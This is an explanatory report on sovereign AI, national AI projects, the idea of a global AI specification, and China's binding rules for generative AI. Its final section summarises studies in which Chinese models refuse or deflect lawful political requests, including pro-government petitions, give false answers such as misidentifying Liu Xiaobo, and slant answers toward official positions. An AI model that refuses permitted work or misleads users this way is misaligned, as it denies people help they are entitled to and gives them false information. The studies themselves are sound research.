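# Sovereign AI, national values and the prospects for a global AI specification

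## What are sovereign AI and a global AI specification?

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a government backs in order to depend less on foreign suppliers. The term covers AI models, the computers that train and run them, and the data that goes into them. Governments from Canada to Japan have funded such projects since 2023, and many say they want AI that fits their own laws, languages and values.

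An AI specification is a written or formal statement of what an AI system must, may and must not do. A global AI specification would be a single one for AI systems everywhere. The most ambitious version would be based on the preferences of the world's population.

Sovereign AI gives each state its own AI, while a global AI specification gives all AI the same rules. Whether the two conflict depends largely on what governments want when they ask for sovereignty, and the term is too vague to show this. A state could insist on its own data centres and still accept shared rules. Another might rent all its AI from abroad but reject a global specification because of one clause about its history.

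### From digital sovereignty to sovereign AI

Digital sovereignty, an older idea than sovereign AI, is a state's claim to decide how companies and public bodies build, supply and govern digital technology in its territory. That claim looked weak in the 1990s. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, recall that it then seemed plausible that global networks would make the state irrelevant. John Perry Barlow expressed that hope in his 1996 Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace. From about 2000, a milder view gained ground, in which the people directly affected by the internet would run it and governments would be one party among several.

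China's government was the first to respond with its own doctrine, mostly called "cyber sovereignty" or "internet sovereignty", because it saw networked communication as a threat to its political system. Russia later adapted the idea, and Western governments came to it through computer security. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how widely US and allied intelligence services were collecting data, demands for national control grew in democracies too.

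Much of the dispute that followed was about where data is stored. Data localisation rules require data to be stored or processed within a given territory. They therefore affect cloud companies, which rent out storage and computing, often from a building in another country. The usual justification is that the rules keep foreign spies and firms away from citizens' data. Pohle and Thiel also mention less publicised motives, such as easier access for the state's own police and intelligence agencies, and income for local internet providers. Deutsche Telekom proposed "Schengen routing", which would have kept traffic within Europe from passing through exchange points outside it, but the plan failed for lack of political support.

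The editorial *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (2025) identifies 2016 as the year when the term "digital sovereignty" became clearly popular. That year, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which also binds companies outside its territory, and China adopted a Cybersecurity Law with localisation provisions. American cloud companies have since responded to the demand. The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* reports that Amazon and Microsoft now offer "sovereign clouds", with dedicated local infrastructure and tighter controls over data. These would satisfy a customer worried about where its records are stored, but not one worried about American ownership.

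Sovereign AI emerged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, calls it an offshoot of digital sovereignty and defines it as a government's policy of bringing AI models, infrastructure and data under domestic control. In his account, digital sovereignty had mostly meant regulating technology made by others, but governments were now also paying for models and supercomputers. He found that their stated aims were to protect national languages and cultures, to have a fallback if foreign suppliers cut them off, and to attract researchers and investment. He adds that a country with its own model might gain more influence in international talks on AI.

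### Jensen Huang's argument

The best-known case for sovereign AI comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. He has a commercial interest in the idea, since the American company designs most of the chips on which AI runs. According to The Economist, he began promoting it late in 2023. He made the case most memorably on 12 February 2024, in conversation with the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Caulfield, in *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's own report of the event, quotes him as saying that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

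The fuller wording on the business news site Zawya has a small but important difference, which is that the country's data codifies its culture. Huang reasons that a country's writings and records hold its culture and belong to the country, and that a model trained on them takes in that culture. In his view, whoever makes the model therefore produces the nation's intelligence, and, as BusinessLIVE (2024) also reported him saying, "You cannot allow that to be done by other people". Caulfield reports that Huang tells leaders the job is neither very costly nor very hard, and that in a developing country he would begin by turning the culture's language and data into a national language model.

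Nvidia gains if governments believe this. It had about 90 percent of the market for commercially available AI chips when The Economist wrote in 2025, and the investment bank Jefferies expected sovereign projects to bring it some $200 billion over the following years. Its largest customers, among them Amazon and Microsoft, were meanwhile designing chips of their own, so governments were a useful second market. None of this makes Huang wrong, but it is a reason to look at where the argument stops. If culture lives in data, a country has grounds for looking after its data and perhaps for training a model on it. It does not follow that the country needs a building full of chips. Singapore's government funded a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION, and its developers trained them on machines rented from Amazon. (The chips in those machines were Nvidia's, so the company was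 paid either way.)

NVIDIA has since edited its report of the Dubai talk, removing "sovereign" from the headline and replacing "sovereign AI" with "AI adapted for each country", but leaving Huang's quotations unchanged. The company still uses the term with investors. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held that August, finance chief Colette Kress reported that the sovereign AI business had more than tripled in a year. She explained that a country will give land and electricity to a regional cloud company in ways that it never would to a large foreign one.

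### Control of what?

Sovereign AI has no settled definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) separates a "harder" notion, in which every component of a country's AI is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which the government keeps some strategic control over what it buys abroad. Most countries cannot afford the hard version, and the soft one may give them a false sense of security because the vendor keeps its leverage. Companies also use the term to mean running AI on their own premises without being tied to one supplier. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, suggests that "AI agency" would be a better name, meaning a country's ability to carry out choices that suit its interests. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found no accepted definition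 of a sovereign language model, so it defined one as a model built mainly by domestic developers, using data that reflects the country's language and culture, and presented as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred models.

It helps to ask what a government controls, because computing, data, models and rules come apart.

Even "compute sovereignty" is ambiguous. Stanford HAI notes that it can refer to where a data centre stands, the nationality of the firm that owns it or the nationality of the chip supplier. The French state owns the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris and recently paid for about 1,500 new AI chips there. The machine is French by the first two tests and American by the third, since Nvidia supplies the chips.

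Control of data means deciding who may collect, store and train on a country's texts and records. It can conflict with other aims also called sovereignty: strict data localisation may strengthen a regulator but hamper research with foreign partners. Control of a model means being able to run it, change it and keep it if the supplier withdraws. Taiwan has much of this control over TAIDE, its national model. TAIDE is built on Llama, which the American company Meta lets others download and alter, so its developers did not choose what Llama had already learned.

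Regulating AI is a separate kind of control from building or hosting it. A legislature can regulate a model that nobody in the country built or hosts, as the European Union did for data with its 2016 regulation. A government with a fine supercomputer may also have no regulator able to inspect what runs on it. A common specification would most directly affect regulation and would not change who owns the chips.

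### Where values enter a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. A chatbot is a language model with further training and some software around it. Developers and operators can put values into a chatbot at four points. A simple question, such as the date of a national holiday, is enough to illustrate them.

The earliest is the training data. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a model for traditional Chinese text. When asked "What is National Day?", it answered 1 October, China's national day, rather than 10 October, Taiwan's. The developers attributed the mistake to unexpected uses and to models' tendency to make things up; Chavez thinks that training data from China probably contributed. Nobody need have intended this, because a model picks up what is common in its training texts. For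 the best-known American models, those texts are overwhelmingly English. Chae and colleagues put the share at roughly 92 to 95 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3.

Post-training, the later stage of training, shapes how a model answers and what it refuses. For the second version of SEA-LION, the Singaporean team took Llama 3, trained it further on Southeast Asian text, and then used post-training to teach it to follow instructions in those languages. Whoever picks the sample answers for post-training also picks a tone, a degree of frankness and a list of subjects to avoid. SEA-LION's developers had complained of a "West Coast American bias" in American models, which Chavez takes as a complaint about their guardrails as well as their data.

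Standing instructions are text that the operator of a service places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. If a model assumes the wrong national holiday, a school service in Taipei could add the line "The user is in Taiwan, where National Day is 10 October." This doesn't change the model itself, and the operator can edit the line in a minute.

An output filter is separate software that checks an answer before the user sees it. The same school could use one to block every reply that gives 1 October as the date, and a ministry elsewhere could block every reply that names an opposition party. The user then gets a refusal, even if the model produced a good answer.

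These four points differ in who has access to them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) gets whatever the training data and post-training have left in it, but not the original operator's instructions and filters. A government that uses a foreign model as its starting point, or base model, therefore inherits a set of values and can try to overwrite them, though how far it succeeds has to be measured. A user sees only the final answer and usually cannot tell which of the four points produced it.

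### What a specification looks like

The familiar kind of AI specification is a document in ordinary language. A developer publishes rules for its models, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, and uses them to guide training and judge behaviour. Such a document can cover almost any topic, including bomb-making and manners. Its weakness is that a person or a model has to interpret it case by case.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much stricter approach, because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier*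 uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces either a proof that the system complies or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. For an AI that searches for new medicines, the specification might cap how dangerous a proposed molecule may be.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, as the proposal makes explicit. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification for n steps inside the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 90 percent over a hundred steps and about 37 percent over a thousand.

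Writing the specification is hard for a different reason. A rule that a robot must not collide with anything translates into mathematics fairly well, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice does not, because harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and on what one counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches from Level 0, no specification at all, to Level 7, a specification that captures everything humans might want in every context. Natural-language rules that an opaque AI system interprets are at Level 2, roughly where a developer's published rules belong.

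The proposal is technical, but it involves politics in two ways. The specification is defined as encoding society's criteria for risk, which should ideally come from "collective deliberation". Its proponents also concede that technical solutions will not be enough unless they are put into practice globally. They allow for several specifications at once, but this helps only if the specifications are compatible, because the framework also requires that a system be able, at least in principle, to satisfy its specification completely. If one country's specification requires an answer about a disputed border and another's forbids it, no system can satisfy both in the same conversation.

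### One text from many preferences

Aggregating preferences means combining what many people want into one result by a fixed procedure, called an aggregation rule. An election does this with voters' preferences among candidates. For an AI specification, somebody would have to ask people how AI should behave, combine their answers and turn the result into clauses that developers can apply.

The method used to combine countries' answers can change the result. Suppose one country has 90 million people and two others have 20 million each, and all are asked whether AI may write jokes about religion. In the large country 60 million say no, and in each small one 15 million say yes. The ban wins by 70 million to 60 million if every person counts equally, but loses by two to one if each country gets one vote. If a clause needs a majority in every country, the specification will include neither answer.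 All three methods are defensible, and a government that can work out the results beforehand may favor the one that gives the result it wants. It may also doubt that a survey of its citizens should bind it at all.

Nobody has yet presented governments with an AI specification aggregated from the whole world. Their conduct since 2023, when they have spent money on AI, passed laws about it and signed or declined common texts, offers some evidence of how they would respond. If they mainly object to foreign values, the wording of the clauses and the room for national versions would matter most. But if they mainly fear that a foreign company or government could switch off their AI, even a specification they fully agreed with would not address that fear.

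## What have states built since 2023, and on whose models?

The Sovereign AI Index, kept by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is the fullest record of sovereign AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one project in January 2023.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the public version of its index, counts a project if a government has put material public investment into domestic computing, models or data and has explicitly tied the project to national strategic interests. The index's methodology paper, *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), excludes the United States and China, laws that only regulate AI, and company projects without state support.

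Governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024 but fewer than the 51 started in the previous six months. Ten countries appeared for the first time, all lower- or middle-income, including Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea. Two in five of the countries with projects have only one, while ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of the total. India has the most, with 11.

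Governments are now mostly starting infrastructure projects, which include data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give researchers or companies time on them. In the first half of 2026, 80 percent of new projects were infrastructure, up from 62 percent in the previous six months, and 5 percent were data projects, such as national collections of training text. Across all 184 projects, 59 percent are infrastructure, 32 percent are models and 9 percent are data.

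Spending is concentrated in fewer countries than the projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed spending, although CNAS warns that its totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Nvidia, an American company, supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies will probably fill it with American chips, and so depend on American chipmakers instead.

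### Adapting a model or training a new one

The index has about 63 model projects, but only 25 name the base model they adapted, so any statement about whose models states build on rests on those 25. Most adapted a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of the foreign bases are American. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25 projects. France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tie for second.

Chinese base models were rare before 2025 and now appear in six countries. Developers in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, had direct technical help from another Chinese company, 01.AI. Several of these countries are close partners of the United States. Pablo Chavez, one of the index's three compilers, notes in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that an Emirati team released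 a model built on Qwen only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a large data-centre project with American companies.

The main reason to adapt an existing model is cost. A developer downloads the base model's parameters, the numbers that its original training produced, and trains them further on local text. Someone else has already paid for the training that gave the model its grammar, general knowledge and ability to write code. Egune AI, a Mongolian company, built its own model instead. Its founder said the first version wrote Mongolian poetry very well, "but its general knowledge was almost zero", Catherine Thorbecke reports in a 2025 Taipei Times column.

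An adapted model also gives a government a good deal of control. Nobody can take back parameters it has downloaded, so it can keep running the model on its own machines whatever the supplier does next. But the supplier decides whether to release another version, and on what terms. Meta has said its newer Muse Spark model is not suitable for open release in its current form, and Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba is signalling a more closed approach too. A country that built on Llama in 2024 could keep its model, along with whatever Meta's training put there, and still fall further behind each year.

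More governments now pay for models trained from scratch, without a foreign base model, because they fear that foreign providers could cut them off. CNAS puts the share at about 40 percent of model projects, a new high, but the index itself lists 21 of about 63, which is a third. The 40 percent figure better fits the data from January 2026, when Chavez counted 17 from-scratch projects and 4 mixed ones out of 50. The from-scratch models are well behind the best models. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

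How much a government has to spend to do better is in dispute. Thorbecke argued that building a model from scratch takes billions of dollars, scarce chips and rare engineers, and that most countries should instead run foreign models locally and build useful applications on them. A year later, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) gave a counterexample in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. Motif Technologies, a South Korean company with fewer than 30 people, trained its Motif 3 model from scratch with about $15 million of computing, including experiments. The model beat the best American open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmark tests.

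The $15 million excludes salaries, and a developer can tune a model to do well on known tests. But almost any government could afford that sum, so Thorbecke's "billions" looks too high for a respectable model, though it may be about right for a leading one. Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, and the best American model scored 63 in November 2026.

### Five national projects

Taiwan's government began the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) partly to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots. An American base model was compatible with that aim, and the developers used Llama 2 and then Llama 3. They trained the models further on traditional Chinese and English text, including government and business data, at Taiwan's national computing centre. Chavez, in a 2024 survey for Lawfare, put the cost at $7.4 million. By 2026 Taiwan was one of the few places with working programmes in computing, models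 and data, and it had started a separate model for its financial sector.

Singapore's publicly funded SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages are no longer built only on Llama. CNAS now lists Singapore among the users of Qwen, which is made in Hangzhou. The SEA-LION team had complained of American bias, but tests of the models' answers would be needed to show whether using a Chinese base removed a bias or replaced it with another. One advantage of adapting existing models is that the team can apply its own regional text and training methods to whichever base is best that year.

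Chile's national AI centre leads **Latam-GPT**, a project with partner institutions across Latin America to build a model that handles the region's languages and history better than imported models do. It also started from Llama. Like SEA-LION, it is meant to serve a whole region whose governments disagree about a great deal, although the CNAS index lists it as Chilean.

**Apertus.** Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre, all public bodies, trained the multilingual model Apertus from scratch and released it in September 2025. They published its training data and methods as well as its parameters (김, 2026, *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*), so outsiders can check what went into it, which is impossible with Meta's Llama. The canton of Ticino has since adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it does this better than Llama Scout.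 Ticino's experience suggests that a modest model tuned for one job can be good enough at it. CNAS presents the case as a trade of capability for domestic control, but Ticino gave up no capability on this task and could also have run Llama Scout on its own machines.

**South Korea's programme** is the most ambitious of the five and the most troubled. The science ministry launched it in June 2025 to end what Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* describes as dependence in technology, culture and economic security. The goal was a Korean model that performed at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones. With a total budget of about $350 million, the ministry chose five teams to compete, gave them chips, data and money for recruitment, and planned to eliminate the weakest about every six months until two were left.

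The first round depended on what counted as "from scratch". Naver, the country's largest internet company, had used parts of Qwen as encoders, the components that turn images and sound into a form the main language model can process. The ministry disqualified Naver in January 2026. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains that teams could use open-source tools but had to train all of the model's parameters themselves, starting from nothing. The model also had to be free of any outside licence that could limit Korean control.

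Motif took the vacant place but was eliminated in the next round, in August. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the three surviving teams, Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, scored 37, 35 and 31. But benchmarks counted for only 40 percent of the result. Motif came last with both the expert reviewers, who graded such things as "ecosystem impact", and the test users, who knew whose model they were using.

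By then the ministry had begun to doubt its own plan. In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the contest's evaluation system lagged behind global standards (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry now intends to choose the two finalists in February 2027 and to start a second, much larger programme a month later, aimed at the most capable models. The second programme has a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), of which 3.9 trillion will buy 10,000 Nvidia chips (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). A professor quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) expects companies and public bodies to abandon the first programme's models if the second succeeds.

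South Korea has a wide gap to close. In November 2026 a senior ministry official put the best Korean score at 47, against 63 for the United States and 60 for China, according to 안 (2026), in *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*. On this index, South Korea's target of 95 percent of the American score would be about 60, which China has reached. Motif 3, which the government had eliminated, also scored 47. Most Koreans don't use a Korean model yet, and in October about 91 percent of the country's AI app users used ChatGPT.

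### What a count of projects shows about motives

Infrastructure makes up 80 percent of new projects, but that is weak evidence that governments care about supply and only talk about values. CNAS set out to track projects that reduce foreign dependence, so a project almost had to reflect a concern with dependence to be included. The count also gives every project the same weight, from Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud to a shared computing centre at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million.

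A state can also have nearly any motive for building a data centre. A ministry needs chips whether it wants a model trained on national literature, jobs or a fallback for its army. A government that cares only about what chatbots tell its citizens may pass a law instead of building anything, and the index would not record that law.

Official statements are of limited use in working out why states build their own models, because they tend to give many reasons at once. The technical report for SK Telecom's model promises to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models" by capturing South Korea's language and culture in depth. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has tried to identify the primary motive of several countries, including Singapore, from national documents and leaders' speeches. This method captures aims that a list of projects misses, but it depends on governments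 being candid. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) warns that talk of sovereignty can mask protectionism, a motive few ministers would admit to.

A government's choices when two of its aims conflict are more informative. Taiwan's choice of Llama as a base makes sense if its main worry was China, but would be odd if it was foreign values in general. South Korea's ministry eliminated the country's best-known internet company over components that process images and sound, which have little to do with political or moral values. Kan and colleagues report, from hearsay, that some of the expert reviewers also marked Motif down because they feared foreign investors could take its technology abroad. The ministry's own first-round benchmarks covered mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety, but not Korean culture, although that was in the programme's statement of purpose.

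## How does China write official values into its models?

China's government, like South Korea's, wants strong domestic models, but it goes much further in prescribing what they may generate. Seven central government ministries and agencies jointly issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT.

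### Whom the Interim Measures bind

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public. They therefore do not cover a Shanghai bank that runs a model only for its own staff, or a Chinese developer whose customers are all abroad.

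Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve ideals, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. Article 4 also bans specific content: incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, material that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". Much of this would be unremarkable in other countries' laws, but the ban on harming the nation's image is different because the Measures do not define such harm, and an accurate answer about a famine could cause it.

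A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, and providers may also be prosecuted under other laws.

Foreign services that break the rules face "technical measures", which in practice means blocking. China had already blocked ChatGPT in February 2023. A foreign company can still reach mainland users with local help. According to *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026), China approved Apple's AI features in July 2026, with Baidu and Alibaba as the reported partners.

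### How a developer complies

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets the numerical thresholds that the Measures leave out. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has been in force since 1 November 2025. It succeeded a technical document of February 2024, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

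The standard lists 31 safety risks. Eight come under the heading of core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

Developers start with the training data, sampling each source, such as a website, before and after collecting from it. They drop the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", then filter the remaining data with keyword lists, classifiers and human checks. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly. Developers who use foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong and Taiwan, must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

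During post-training, the developer can use sample answers that human reviewers have approved. It also compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, contain questions that the model should refuse and questions that it should answer. The main checks are these:

| What is checked | Sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Random sample, before and after collection | At most 5% bad content |
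| Filtered training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

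The 5 percent limit on data sources and the 90 percent pass rate are in the body of the standard. The other figures, including the sizes of the question banks, are in an appendix marked "for reference".

The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A developer therefore cannot comply by making its model refuse everything about Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the political system without producing any of the listed risks, and the safest way to do that is to give something close to the official account. However, *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the think tank CEIAS, says that companies most likely write these questions themselves. If so, they can pass while their models still refuse harmless questions on related subjects.

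The last step before launch is filing. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes similar duties in rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. An app that only calls a model already on file registers with a local office instead. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions by 31 October 2026. CEIAS gives 611 and 306 for November 2025, so filed services have roughly doubled and registrations roughly tripled in about a year.

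After launch, the provider must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter banned content. It is uncertain how closely companies follow these rules. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) expresses doubt that they will heed every requirement while rushing out new models.

### New rules and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CAC has also run enforcement campaigns. During one from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Separate measures on AI that imitates human companionship and conversation took effect in July 2026.

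Higher-level law is changing too. A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect at the start of 2026, and Merits & Tree described it in January as a foundation for AI governance. In July the CAC published a second draft of new general rules for internet services. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the draft has 94 articles and a new section on AI-based services. That section would bar companies from forcing users to use AI and from using algorithms to disrupt public opinion online or evade supervision.

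### How Chinese models answer political questions

Chinese models refuse far more political questions about China than American ones do. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between zero and 2.8 percent.

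Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models.

Pan and Xu found that a model's origin affected refusals much more than the language of the question did. If Chinese training data alone explained the refusals, language should have mattered more. The gap between Chinese and other models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Measures took effect, refused least. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved the cause.

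In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. In English, the four models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign country and 28.5 percent of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in Chinese cities.

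The models refused 59.7 percent of requests to mobilise people, compared with 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people even when the purpose was to support the government. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. The models distinguished less between criticism and mobilisation than those censors did, since they also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone.

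When the team repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries fell from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models deflected more often, for instance by pointing the user to official channels. Deflections made up 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English, so counting only refusals makes the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

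In the same study, American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, rejecting 22.9 percent of those requests and none about the foreign country. Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant sign that Chinese models were stricter than American ones specifically about political requests, compared with other harmful requests. The evidence for a distinctive sensitivity to China is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a general aversion to politics.

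In April 2026, CEIAS tested DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 for slant in answers about other countries, using 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On the ten most affected topics, official Chinese positions displaced much or all of the answer in 24 percent of cases in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. Kimi's answer about how Australia views the international order soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, and Qwen's answer about Taiwan's national cuisine began with the claim that Taiwan is part of China. These percentages are averages, and the models differed widely. GLM-5 went from 8 percent in English to 62 percent in Mandarin, while Qwen stayed at about 14 percent in both. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because CEIAS ran each question once and used another AI model, Claude, to score the answers.

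Slant can also enter a model without any order from a regulator. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight et al., 2026) found that an open-weight model answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions after further training on Chinese state media. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that these models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus. Neither model's developer had to satisfy the CAC, but both models had probably learned from Chinese text that the state had shaped.

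All these tests concentrate on sensitive subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused only 2.5 percent of prompts in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese across a much broader set of social issues. The official values are also mostly political. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ten Chinese models answered surveys of personal morality more like Americans than like Chinese people.

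### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 about 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service. For some topics, they received only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A user who downloads the model's weights (its parameters) avoids this blocking, but not the restrictions that the model learned in training.

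According to CEIAS, an earlier study, *R1dacted*, found that DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers even when researchers ran the weights locally. Chinese rules give developers a reason to put restrictions in the weights. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any other processing, and the 90 percent pass rate applies to that output. A developer with an unrestricted model and an excellent filter would therefore fail.

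The Measures do not require the same restrictions in a model offered only abroad. But training a second version costs money, and a company that releases its domestic model worldwide exports the restrictions with it. A government that adapts Qwen for its national model should test for these restrictions in its own language, since CEIAS found almost no sign of them when it tested GLM-5 in English.

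### Sovereignty or censorship?

The Chinese government holds that each state may govern information according to its own conditions. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in December 2015, Xi Jinping called for respect for each country's right to choose its own path of internet development and model of regulation. Recent draft rules apply this idea within China. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026) would require internet services to accept the Party's leadership and follow core socialist values. It also provides for action against online threats to national security and the public interest, whether from inside or outside China.

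This argument has some force. Every state restricts some speech, and nobody has shown that an American company's rules are the right ones for China. Most of the 31 risks in the standard, such as discrimination and violations of privacy, would worry regulators almost anywhere.

Critics object to the political part, which Pan and Xu call censorship. They define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out under compulsion. A model that tells users Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is giving them false information, whatever country they live in. The restrictions also go beyond protecting public order, since the models refused to help with lawful petitions supporting the government.

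The CEIAS results raise a difficulty for the government's argument that each state may govern information according to its own conditions. If so, Kenya's conditions should count when a Kenyan asks a model about Kenya, and an answer that gives Beijing's position instead is hard to defend. The government could reply that foreigners are free to use another model, which is true but does not help those who cannot tell that the answer is slanted.

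### A specification already in force

China is the clearest example of a state with a binding AI specification. Article 4 sets out what models may not produce, the standard turns these prohibitions into tests with pass marks, and the CAC can suspend a service that breaks the rules. More than 1,200 services have gone through the process. Unlike OpenAI, which can rewrite its Model Spec when it likes, a Chinese provider must follow rules that the state has written.

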